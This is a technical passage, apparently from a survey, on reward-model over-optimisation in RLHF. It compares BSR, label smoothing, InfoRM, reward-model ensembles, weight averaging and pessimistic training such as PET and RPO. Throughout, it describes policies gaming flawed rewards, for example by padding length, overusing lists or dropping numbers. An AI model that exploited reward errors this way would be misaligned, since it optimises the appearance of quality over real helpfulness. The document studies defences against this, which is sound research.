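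BSR has been tested in policy training as well as on benchmarks. In the gold-model experiment, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. The gold score stalled in the second half of training with the plain reward model but kept rising with BSR. Milder optimisation could explain part of this difference, because shrinking all the scores at a fixed KL coefficient has the same effect as lowering η.

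The result was more striking with the larger reward models. The policy trained with BSR (λ = 0.001) wrote answers that averaged 1,337 in length, compared with 2,180 for the policy trained on the plain model and 2,247 before reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers and a correction removes the advantage of length, the BSR policy's win rate was 9.02 per cent, compared with 8.41 per cent for the plain model's policy. The paper's abstract reports this 0.6-point gain as a "7%" improvement, which is relative. The plain reward model was another group's published checkpoint, so its training may also have differed in ways other than the penalty. The much shorter answers are better evidence than the small change in win rate that BSR reduced a bias.

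### Softening the labels

Iterative data smoothing, the 2024 method of Zhu and colleagues, works on the labels. Each comparison i starts with a label y_i = 1, meaning that the annotator's choice is certain. Each round of training has two steps:

1. Update the reward model's parameters with step size α to reduce the loss −y_i log σ(m_i) − (1 − y_i) log σ(−m_i), averaged over the comparisons.
2. Replace each label with (1 − β) y_i + β σ(m_i), using the margins of the updated model.

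Here β sets how fast the labels change. Suppose β = 0.7 and, after the first round, the model gives the preferred response a 60 per cent chance of winning. The new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The best margin for that label is 0.94, whereas the best margin for the original label of 1 is infinite.

The method's effect on a pair depends on whether its scores or its labels change faster. If the pair appears in many comparisons, its margin moves quickly and fits the data before the labels have changed much. If the pair is rare, its margin moves slowly, so its label drifts towards the model's existing prediction and the margin stays near its starting value.

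A calculation makes this exact when every response has its own score and the steps are very small. Let α now be the step size per comparison. One comparison raises the preferred response's score at the rate α(y − σ(m)), while its label falls at the rate β(y − σ(m)). The total rise is therefore α/β times the fall in the label. Since a label can't fall by more than 1, no single comparison can raise a score by more than α/β. Adding up the effects of all the comparisons shows that, if all scores start at zero, training ends at the scores that minimise

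sum of log(1 + exp(−m)) over comparisons + (β/2α) × sum of squared scores over responses.

So in this simplified setting, iterative data smoothing also penalises squared scores, but it treats rare responses differently from a squared version of BSR. BSR applies its penalty every time a response appears in a batch, so a response with 1,000 comparisons incurs 1,000 penalties. Smoothing penalises each response only once, so the penalty has much less effect on a response with 1,000 comparisons than on a response with one.

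In the example with 1,000 comparisons of one pair and a single lucky win for the third response, setting α/β = 0.1 gives final scores of 0.46 for the best response, −0.52 for the other response in the pair, and 0.06 for the lucky one, which is close to its starting value. A squared BSR penalty with λ = 0.01 would instead leave the lucky response about 3.3 points ahead of the best one.

The theorem that Zhu and colleagues prove covers a single pair, again with separate scores and very small steps. Let μ be the share of comparisons won by one response, n the number of comparisons and T the training time. If βT is at most a small number ε while αnT is large, the win probability implied by the scores differs from μ by at most

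max(2(1 − exp(−ε)), exp(−μ(1 − μ)αnT)).

This guarantee is good for a pair with many comparisons and mixed results. For a pair compared once, μ is 0 or 1, so the second term equals 1 and the bound is uninformative. The theorem's equations also differ from the algorithm in using one soft label for all wins and its complement for all losses. With mixed results, training under those equations can settle only at a margin of zero, so training for too long would erase even well-supported margins. The algorithm gives each comparison its own label, and in the calculation above the well-supported margins survive. Neither argument extends to a full neural network, where an update for one pair also changes the scores of others.

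Zhu and colleagues tested the method by training small policies. They relabelled a public dataset with a 6-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Under the standard loss, error on new comparisons began to rise after one or two passes through the data, but with smoothing it kept falling until training converged. They then used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter policy on each reward model, using the reward model checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The gold reward fell within a few thousand steps with the standard reward models but continued to grow with smoothing. The comparison was fairly strict because the standard models had already benefited from early stopping.

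Smoothing reduces chance errors for rarely compared responses, but does not correct a preference that annotators share and express consistently, such as a liking for long answers. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such bias may also contribute to over-optimisation.

### Compressing the representation

InfoRM is designed to make reward models rely less on misleading cues. It places an information bottleneck between the language model and the score, so the score depends only on a compressed description of the response. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest version, which extends a 2024 conference paper.

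An encoder, built from the language model, turns each prompt and response x into a mean and a variance for every coordinate of a latent vector. The system draws the vector s at random from this normal distribution, and a small network g converts it into a score. Training maximises

log σ(g(s_preferred) − g(s_rejected)) − β × (KL for the preferred response + KL for the rejected one).

Each KL term measures how far a response's latent distribution lies from a fixed normal distribution centred at zero. This β sets the strength of the compression. If the fixed distribution has a variance of 1, a coordinate with mean u and variance v adds ½(u² + v − 1 − log v) to the KL term. A coordinate with u = 0 and v = 1 for every response adds nothing, but it also carries no information about the response. A coordinate that separates responses clearly, with means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 0.25, adds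 2.3 per response. The loss therefore favours keeping a feature only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh this penalty.

InfoRM's compression removes features that help little in predicting the labels, but it doesn't separate misleading features from real ones when both predict the labels well. If annotators usually chose the longer answer, length would be useful for prediction and take little information to encode. Policies trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter answers than those trained on a standard reward model, so the compression seems to have weakened the length bias, although the objective doesn't guarantee this.

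The latent space also provides a warning signal. Miao and colleagues measured how far each response from the trained policy lay from the reference policy's responses, using the Mahalanobis distance:

D(s) = √((s − c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (s − c)),

where c and S are the mean and covariance of the reference responses. The distance counts a deviation more heavily in directions where the reference responses vary little. If those responses follow a normal distribution, D² has a known chi-squared distribution, and a response counts as an outlier when a distance that large would have a probability below 1 per cent. The share of outliers stayed low early in policy training and then rose sharply. Responses that GPT-4 marked as over-cautious, off-target or repetitive were consistently among the outliers. In a standard reward model's hidden states, the outliers did not match these faults reliably.

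A developer could use the share of outliers to decide when to stop training, without a gold model. But this share measures novelty relative to the reference policy, so a very good response of a new kind might also count as an outlier. Miao and colleagues report low outlier shares for their own method, but these are weaker evidence than an independent judgement because InfoRM supplies both the reward and the outlier measure. They also use the distance as a penalty during policy training, which affects the policy but not the reward model's loss.

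The main test of InfoRM used PPO to train policies from four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each pair of final answers in both orders. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the InfoRM policy won and lost; the rest were ties. The InfoRM policies were trained without a KL penalty.

| Base model | Against standard, helpfulness | Against standard, harmlessness | Against standard with KL, helpfulness | Against standard with KL, harmlessness |
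|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 58.5 / 13.9 | 63.6 / 7.6 | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 40.5 / 20.1 | 69.2 / 6.5 | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.5 / 8.6 | 68.6 / 9.5 | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1 / 13.4 | 69.7 / 5.9 | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 |

InfoRM wins easily against a standard reward model when neither policy has a KL penalty. On harmlessness prompts, adding a KL penalty to the standard model's policy removes nearly all of that advantage, and for two of the four base models InfoRM then loses slightly more often than it wins. Its win rate on those prompts also declined late in training, so some over-optimisation remained. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM beats the standard model with or without the penalty.

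Benchmark accuracy would not have predicted differences this large. On held-out comparisons from the training datasets, InfoRM and the standard model were almost equally accurate for three of the four base models. On RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, InfoRM gained 1.2 to 3.8 points, and on RM-Bench it gained at most 1.2.

### Responses absent from the data

None of these methods can supply information that the comparisons lack. Two populations of annotators could agree on every pair in the dataset but disagree about some response outside it. Both would produce the same data, so any training method that uses only those data would give both the same reward model, and its score for that response must be wrong for at least one of them. A better penalty can't fix this, which is one reason coverage matters.

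A wrong score does not always lead to a bad policy, though. In the earlier example, responses a, b and c have true rewards of 0, 1 and −1. If c never appears in the comparisons, fitting separate scores with a weak penalty on their squares leaves a and b near −0.5 and 0.5, and c at 0. That overrates c by 1.5 points relative to the other two. Yet at η = 2 the policy produces c less than 1 per cent of the time, and expected true reward is 0.87, compared with 0.88 under correct scores. The penalty gives c a moderate default score, which is good enough when the response is rare and the optimisation pressure is limited.

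A neural network scores an unseen response by the features it shares with responses in the data, rather than leaving it at a default score. A long, empty answer can therefore score highly because long, useful answers did. Shrinking every score by the same factor would leave that answer at the top. A penalty helps only if it changes which features the network relies on. The shorter answers under BSR and InfoRM suggest that this sometimes happens.

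In their gold-model experiment, Hong and colleagues measured agreement with the gold ranking by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With the plain loss, their 1-billion-parameter reward model had a τ of 0.616 on new prompts with responses from familiar language models, but this fell to 0.507 when the responses came from unfamiliar models. BSR raised the second figure to 0.521, recovering about an eighth of the drop.

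## Ensembles and averaged reward models

A single reward model will score any response, however unfamiliar, without indicating how reliable the score is. Training an ensemble of several reward models can help show this. The models usually learn from the same comparisons, but in a different order and with different random initial weights in the layer that outputs the score. They roughly agree on responses similar to the training data, because the comparisons constrain their scores there. On unfamiliar responses they extrapolate differently, so wide disagreement suggests that the data do not cover the response.

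Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured this effect. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on summarisation and dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning changed the policy.

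### Three scoring rules

Coste and colleagues compared three ways to turn the members' scores R₁, …, R_k into one reward:

- the mean of the scores;
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

Suppose four models score response A at 2, 2, 2 and −1, and all score response B at 1.2. The variance of A's scores is 1.69.

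| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.25 | 1.20 | A |
| Minimum | −1.00 | 1.20 | B |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.41 | 1.20 | B |

The third rule chooses B for any λ above 0.03. B is the better choice if the other three models overrate A. If the fourth model is wrong instead, the two cautious rules select a response worth 1.2 over one worth 2. Under a KL penalty, overrating a rare response usually does more harm than underrating it, which is a reason to prefer the cautious rules.

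The three rules belong to one family. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing the single score with a distribution of possible rewards and deriving the effective reward from it. One of its two routes is to guard against the worst distribution close to the model's own, with closeness measured by KL divergence. Applied to an ensemble's scores, the standard formula for this is

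−(1/τ) log( average of exp(−τ R_i) ),

where τ sets the degree of caution. For small τ this is approximately the mean minus τ/2 times the variance, and as τ grows it approaches the minimum. At τ = 1, response A gets 0.25.

All of this assumes that the members' scores share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not ensure. Adding 3 to both of the fourth model's scores would make A's scores 2, 2, 2 and 2, and B's 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 4.2, so the minimum and the variance rule would both switch to A. A's mean would still be 0.05 higher than B's. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every pair's average towards zero.

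The same problem arises in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The log ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy acts as an implicit reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies this way and takes the minimum of their implicit rewards, after centring each policy's reward using responses to the same prompt that were not in that policy's training data.

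### The 2023 experiments

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble had five reward models, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each, and the policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

Under best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter models, all three rules raised the final gold score above the single-model average, by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The mean was the only rule that over-optimised, and it did so only with noisy labels.

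Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and variance rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

The choice of rule also mattered more under PPO than under best-of-n. With noisy labels and the largest reward models, the PPO policy trained on the ensemble mean beat policies trained on single models in 56.2 per cent of comparisons, and the variance rule raised this to 63.1 per cent. Under best-of-n, the figures were 72.3 and 73.8 per cent. With the smallest reward models, PPO on the mean won only 50.8 per cent of comparisons, against 59.0 per cent for the variance rule. During PPO on noisy labels, disagreement among the ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold under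 the mean but only by about 20 per cent under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. Without the penalty, the policy apparently drifted towards responses that some members overrated, which may explain the difference in win rates.

Developers could not have avoided over-optimisation by using validation loss to pick a single member. The reward model with the highest loss did not over-optimise, while others with lower losses did. Ensembles of four worked about as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

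The artificial label noise probably made the method look more effective than it is. Unlike a bias that annotators share, randomly flipped labels contain no consistent error that all the members could learn.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of reward models that shared one pretraining run with ensembles drawn from five runs. They used human comparisons of Reddit summaries and assistant dialogues, and a third task that rewarded news summaries for factual consistency. On Reddit, with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the summaries a single model picked by best-of-n selection beat unselected ones 85.3 per cent of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90 per cent for an ensemble from five. Models from the same pretraining run as the one that chose a response gave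 it higher scores than models from other runs did, so a good part of the error came from pretraining.

Under reinforcement learning, the score given by the larger reward model fell most often for policies trained on single reward models and least often for policies trained on ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs. A judge that had not been trained on the human comparisons detected more over-optimisation than the larger reward model, which had been trained on them.

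The cautious rules did less well here than in the Coste experiments. Taking the mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, and taking the minimum did worse overall. Cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries, where the members' scores may have varied more. Two of the three sizes that Coste and colleagues tested were smaller than any in this study, which may partly explain the difference.

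Even the most diverse ensembles failed in obvious ways. About 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected dialogue responses in the human data contained lists, but after reinforcement learning on the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer chances for error. In each case all the ensemble members scored the change as an improvement, so a penalty on disagreement could not have prevented it.

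Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why in a short calculation. Let each member's error on a response be c + u_i, where all k members share c and each u_i is independent. Then

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k,

expected disagreement = (k − 1)/k × Var(u).

Averaging reduces only the independent part of the members' errors, and disagreement between members measures only that part. The shared part can't be detected from the members' scores, because if a response's true quality were higher by some amount and every member's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be the same.

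Shared errors also limit the value of a larger ensemble. If the members' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging k members reduces the variance as much as averaging k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and an ensemble of any size is equivalent to at most 2. Afrin and Shihab apply this to best-of-K sampling. If the errors have light tails, the selected response's expected overestimate, apart from a constant for each prompt, is at most √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the ensemble mean's error when errors are normal. With K = 1,000 and an error variance of 1 for each member, the bound is 3.7 for one reward model and 1.7 for five independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, it is 2.9 for five models and still 2.6 for a hundred.

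The bound also holds for a search that uses earlier scores to choose later responses, but only if the errors stay centred on zero and light-tailed whatever the search has already found. Policy training is unlikely to meet that condition, because it moves towards responses that the ensemble overrates.

Measuring the error that all ensemble members share requires an outside standard. If that standard is a single stronger judge, its own noise is indistinguishable from the shared error. Afrin and Shihab address this by using two standards with independent errors, ideally of different kinds, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge.

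Another response is to measure uncertainty without relying on disagreement between models. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant approach but also lists methods that need only one reward model. In mean-variance estimation, the model predicts a variance along with each score, which captures noise in the labels rather than a lack of data. The Laplace approximation puts a normal distribution over some of the parameters, often just the last layer. If the score is w·h, where h is the hidden state and the weights w have covariance S, its variance is hᵀSh. This variance is large when h points in a direction that the comparisons barely constrain, even if several networks would have agreed on the score. However, it can detect only the kinds of novelty that show up in h.

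### Averaging the weights

Every member of an ensemble has to score every response during policy training. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) merge the members into one network, so only one model has to score each response. They fine-tune M reward models from the same pretrained language model, varying the data order, learning rate, dropout and starting checkpoint. They then average the models' parameters, φ̄ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M)/M, and use the result as an ordinary reward model.

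Averaging the weights of these fine-tuned models works because shared pretraining keeps them close together. Averaging unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model. Near the average weights φ̄, each member's score is approximately r(φ̄) plus the gradient times (φ_i − φ̄). The differences (φ_i − φ̄) sum to zero across members, so the average of the members' scores is approximately r(φ̄), the score of the merged model.

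The two kinds of averaging differ beyond this approximation. Ramé and colleagues consider a simplified two-layer model with a feature that each training run learns with probability p. Averaging scores gives the feature a weight proportional to p, whereas averaging weights gives it p², because both layers must learn it. With weight averaging, a feature with p = 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with p = 0.3, rather than three times. Weight averaging should therefore suppress quirks of individual runs, including memorised labelling errors. When the team swapped 25 per cent of the training labels, the weight-averaged model fit the wrong labels less closely than the ensemble did and was slightly more accurate on responses from new policies.

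In reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, a policy trained on six merged reward models won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against one trained on the best single model. The judge was the same prompted language model that had labelled the training data, so the figure measures agreement with that labeller. Quality still collapsed eventually, but averaging more models delayed the collapse. Merging ten models instead of six delayed it without raising peak quality, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate. Ramé and colleagues tested ordinary ensembles with only two members, to limit costs, and merging two models beat them.

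A bias that every run learns has p close to 1, so averaging does not remove it. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each model relies on length, the merged one probably will too. Merging also discards the disagreement between members, and it rules out members from separate pretraining runs, the source of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

### Splitting one model into experts and merging them

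*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, creates the diversity inside a single training run. The method starts with a fine-tuned language model and copies each feed-forward layer, the block that processes each token separately, into eight "experts". This conversion to a mixture of experts is called upcycling. One expert processes every token and supplies a fixed share α = 0.75 of the layer's output. For each token, a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven experts to supply the rest.

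After training on preference data, Fu and Xue merge the experts in each layer into one:

merged weights = α × shared expert + Σ g_e × expert e,

where the g_e add up to 1 − α. They fit the g_e on 1,000 comparisons, with everything else frozen. The merged reward model has the same structure as the original.

The savings are clear in their measurements on a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

| Reward model | Training time | Time to score a batch |
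|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 hour | 382 ms |
| Ensemble of four | 4 hours | 1,544 ms |
| Experts, unmerged | 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| Experts, merged | 2 hours | 382 ms |

The gains in quality are less certain. GPT-4.1 nano compared the final policies' answers. With six active experts during training, the merged model's policy won 36.4 per cent of comparisons against the single model's policy and lost 21.3 per cent. It won 22.0 per cent against the ensemble mean's policy and lost 17.6 per cent. The remaining comparisons were ties. With four active experts, it lost to the ensemble mean's policy more often than it won. On the helpfulness comparisons, accuracy was 57.6 per cent for the merged model, about 55 per cent for the ensembles and 44.6 per cent for the single model. The single model was easy to beat because it scored below chance, and the merged model's lead of 2 or 3 points over the ensembles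 could be luck on a test of 500 comparisons.

During PPO, policies trained on the merged models generally reached higher gold scores than those trained on the ensembles or on three weight-averaged models. Their gold scores still fell after peaking but stayed well above the single model's. With six active experts, the unmerged version's gold score generally kept rising while the merged version's declined, so merging may have reduced robustness in exchange for faster scoring. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was used to evaluate, so it may share some of their errors.

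## Training a reward model against the worst-case policy

Taking the minimum of an ensemble's scores protects against the errors of a few reward models, all trained in similar ways. Minimax training considers every reward model that fits the comparisons reasonably well. Among these, the developer looks for one under which even the best policy scores only slightly higher than a baseline, so that optimisation has few overestimates to exploit.

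### The pessimistic objective

Ordinary training settles on a well-fitting reward model without considering which policy it will produce. The pessimistic objective does consider this. It minimises, over reward models r,

max_π { E_π[r] − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_ref) } − E_base[r] + λ × (average Bradley–Terry loss).

The baseline is a fixed distribution over responses, usually the reference policy or the preferred responses in the data. Without it, the model could lower the objective without limit by subtracting a constant from every score, which leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. The weight λ sets how closely the model must fit the comparisons. A very large λ makes this equivalent to ordinary training, while a very small one lets the model contradict its labels to keep the policy's advantage over the baseline low. Some versions omit the KL penalty.

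For a single prompt, the maximum over policies equals (1/η) log Z, as in the derivation of the optimal policy. Its derivative with respect to the score of a response y is π_r(y), the probability of y under the policy that is optimal for r. Subtracting the baseline term leaves

π_r(y) − π_base(y).

Each training step therefore lowers the scores of responses that the optimised policy produces more often than the baseline does, and raises the scores of those it produces less often.

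In the three-response example at η = 2, the policy trained on the faulty proxy produces the overrated response c 49 per cent of the time. With the reference policy as the baseline, the derivative of the pessimistic term with respect to c's score is 0.48. The corresponding derivative of the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is 0.014 on pairs from the reference policy, because few of those pairs contain c. Before weighting by λ, the pessimistic term therefore pushes c's score down about 34 times as hard, and it needs no new labels.

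Now suppose that c appears in no comparisons, while a and b appear in many. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't affect c's score, so the score settles where the derivative is zero, at π_r(c) = π_base(c). The optimised policy then produces c 1 per cent of the time, as often as the reference policy did. With λ = 10, c scores 0.57 points above a, although its true reward is a point lower. This error does little harm, and expected true reward is 0.82, compared with 0.88 under correct scores and −0.05 under the faulty proxy. Part of the shortfall arises because the penalty also shrinks the well-supported margin between b and a, from 1 to 0.83.

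The choice of baseline matters for such responses. If the baseline is the set of preferred responses, c never occurs in it, so the derivative stays positive and c's score falls without limit.

### Convexity in the scores

For any fixed policy, the expected score E_π[r] is a weighted sum of the scores, and the KL penalty does not depend on them. The maximum over policies is therefore a maximum of linear functions, which is convex. Given two sets of scores, the policy that is best at their midpoint has a value there equal to the average of its values at the two ends. Its value at each end is at most the maximum there, so the maximum at the midpoint can't exceed the average of the maxima at the ends. This argument works for any class of policies, with or without a KL penalty. The baseline term is linear in the scores and the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in them, so the whole objective is convex.

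This carries over to a linear reward model, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), where φ is a fixed list of features and training changes only the weights w. Every local minimum is then a global one. Freezing a language model and training only a last linear layer gives a model of this kind.

When the reward model is a neural network, the loss is not convex even before the policy enters the problem. In a network so small that the margin on a single comparison is the product of two weights, u and v, the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.31 at both u = v = 1 and u = v = −1, but 0.69 at the midpoint, where both weights are zero. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The gradient at the midpoint is also zero, so it is a stationary point with the same loss as random guessing. Gradient descent can still lower the pessimistic objective for networks, but it isn't guaranteed to find the minimum.

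### Pessimistic reward fine-tuning

The objective also poses a practical problem, because the best policy changes whenever the reward model does, and training a new policy after every update would be far too slow. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a method called PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning), which replaces the best policy with best-of-n sampling (called "rejection sampling" in the paper) and drops the KL penalty.

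PET starts from a reward model trained in the ordinary way and repeats three steps:

1. For each prompt in a batch, draw n responses from the base policy, score them with the current reward model and keep the one with the highest score. Draw one more response from the reference policy.
2. Compute the loss: the winner's score, minus the reference response's score, plus λ times the Bradley–Terry loss on a batch of human comparisons.
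3. Take a gradient step on the reward model's weights, treating the sampled responses as fixed.

Among policies that draw n samples from the same base policy and choose one, best-of-n sampling solves the inner maximisation exactly, because it chooses the sample with the highest score under r. Step 3 can also hold the responses fixed. Unless two responses are tied, a small enough change in the reward model does not change which one is chosen, so the gradient needs no term for a change in the choice. The method therefore avoids the instability of training two networks against each other.

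Xu and colleagues used n = 64, λ = 10, a single pass through the data and a very small learning rate. The base and reference policies were the same fine-tuned model, but they sampled the base at a higher temperature to make its responses more varied. They report that the fine-tuned reward model fitted the comparisons as well as the original did.

Their main test was on summaries of Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model each had about 1 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter model judged the policy's summaries against human ones. The table gives win rates after PPO and how far the policy moved from the reference.

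| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, the ordinary reward model's policy collapsed, but PET's did not. This is strong evidence that PET removed errors that PPO would otherwise have exploited. The evidence that PET produces better final policies is much weaker, since PET without a penalty beat the ordinary model with a penalty by only 0.6 points. In direct comparisons over two random seeds, PET's policy won 57.2 per cent of the time against ordinary PPO with a penalty, and 51.2 per cent against direct preference optimisation (DPO). Combining PET with the penalty was worse than using either alone.

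Under best-of-n sampling, PET's win rates ranged from 36.6 to 39.2 per cent for n between 16 and 128, while the ordinary model's rose from 28.4 to 34.2. The ordinary model had not begun to decline by n = 128, so PET improved the ranking of responses in that test, but there was no collapse for it to prevent. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, PET scored 98.3 on the first seed and DPO scored 95.0. PET's reported average over two seeds was 96.1, which implies a score of about 93.9 on the second, so its lead over DPO may be luck.

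A policy at 114 nats is also very different from the ones PET trains against, since best-of-64 sampling reaches only about 3.2 nats. PET lowered the scores of responses that the base policy could produce within 64 attempts, and the improvement extended to responses it would almost never produce. That could happen if the fine-tuning weakened features that both kinds of response share, but the experiment does not establish the reason.

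### An adversarial reward as a supervised loss

If the KL penalty stays in the objective, the reward model can drop out of it altogether. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use the closed form of the optimal policy, which makes every score a function of that policy's probabilities:

r(x, y) = (1/η) log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + (1/η) log Z(x).

Substituting this into the pessimistic objective cancels log Z(x), since it appears once in the maximum over policies and once, with the opposite sign, in the baseline term. Apart from a constant, what remains is

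−(1/η) E_base[log π_r(y | x)] + λ × (Bradley–Terry loss with scores (1/η) log(π_r / π_ref)).

The first term is the ordinary supervised loss for training a language model to imitate the baseline responses, and the second is the DPO loss. Developers were already adding a supervised loss to DPO, and this derivation justifies the practice by showing that imitating good responses has the same effect as choosing the reward model pessimistically. The method, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), trains the policy on the sum of the two losses and needs neither a separate reward model nor any sampling when the baseline is the preferred responses.

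Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain only one comparison, in which the first beat the second. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of those two responses' probabilities, so it reaches its minimum whenever the second has probability zero, even if the first and third have probability 0.5 each. Adding the supervised term for the preferred response moves all the probability to the first. Changing the KL coefficient cannot favour the first response over the third, because for each comparison it changes the size of DPO's gradient but not its direction.

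Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two open 7-billion-parameter models. In ordinary DPO training, the probability of the preferred responses falls steadily, which they interpret as over-optimisation. RPO greatly reduced this fall, but the gains in quality were small. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56 per cent of the time for one model and 54 per cent for the other, on 150 prompts each, with a standard error of about 4 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, RPO's length-corrected win rate was 23.3 per cent to DPO's 21.2 for the first model, and 15.5 to 15.4 for the second. In the summarisation experiment by Xu and colleagues, RPO's win rate against human summaries was 34.0 per cent, lower than plain DPO's 38.8.

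### A guarantee that needs only partial coverage

The two papers prove nearly the same theorem. Pick any policy π as a competitor. For PET, it has to be a best-of-n policy with the same base and the same n. With N comparisons and probability at least 1 − p, the competitor's expected true reward exceeds the trained policy's by at most

(1 + e^R)² × (C² + 1) × √(6 log(K/p)) / (4√N).

Here R is a bound on the size of the scores, and K measures roughly how many clearly different reward models the class contains. RPO's bound has an additional term, the competitor's KL divergence from the reference policy, divided by √N. Xu and colleagues cite that term as evidence that a KL penalty makes a pessimistic method more cautious than necessary.

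The coefficient C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all reward models in the class, of a model's error about the competitor's advantage over the baseline to its root-mean-square error on the labelled pairs. C depends on the competitor and the baseline but not on the trained policy, which is the main theoretical benefit of pessimism. The earlier coverage bound for ordinary training required data on the responses that the trained policy produces, which may be the ones nobody labelled. With pessimism, the data only need to cover some good policy for the trained policy to do nearly as well.

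The reason is that a pessimistic reward model can't overrate its own policy by much. Write A_r(π) for a policy's advantage over the baseline under reward r, let r̂ be the trained reward model with policy π̂, and let h be the true reward. If r̂ minimises A_r(π̂) + λ × loss(r), its total is no higher than that of h, so

A_r̂(π̂) ≤ A_h(π̂) + λ × (loss(h) − loss(r̂)).

With enough comparisons, the true reward fits them almost as well as any model does, so the last term is small. That leaves only the error about the competitor, which C bounds.

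The step from "r̂ minimises" onwards requires r̂ to be the worst reward model for the fixed policy π̂, whereas training minimises an objective in which the policy changes along with the reward model. The two agree when the order of the minimum and the maximum makes no difference. Liu and colleagues prove this for a compact class of reward models under a condition close to convexity. Linear models satisfy it, and the KL penalty then makes the policy unique. The proof for PET takes the same step without a penalty and without stating such a condition. Its theorem might therefore not apply to a neural network reward model, even one trained perfectly.

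The bound is also very loose. Both theorems assume that the class contains the true reward and that all scores lie within fixed limits, and the factor (1 + e^R)² grows exponentially with those limits. If scores lie between −5 and 5, the bound exceeds the whole range of scores until N reaches about 7.5 million, even with C and the logarithm both set to 1, which is generous. The bound explains why pessimism helps but does not predict how well a method will do on a realistic dataset. PET's theorem also does not cover its most striking result, because the policy that avoided over-optimisation without a penalty came from PPO, not best-of-n sampling.

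### Penalising gaps in either direction

The pessimistic objective is one-sided, since it restrains overestimates and tolerates underestimates. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose a two-sided alternative. They want a learned model to predict the value of every policy accurately, so they minimise the largest gap:

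min over learned models, max over policies, | true value of π − estimated value of π |.

With one prompt and no restriction on policies, this gap is the largest error on any single response, because some policy produces only that response. Its size doesn't depend on the direction of the error. In the three-response example, the gap is 4 whether the model scores c 4 points too high or 4 points too low, although under a KL penalty at η = 2 the overestimate causes nearly five times as much regret. A two-sided model is more useful to a developer who wants to compare policies or reuse the model, but more demanding than necessary for one who only wants a good policy.

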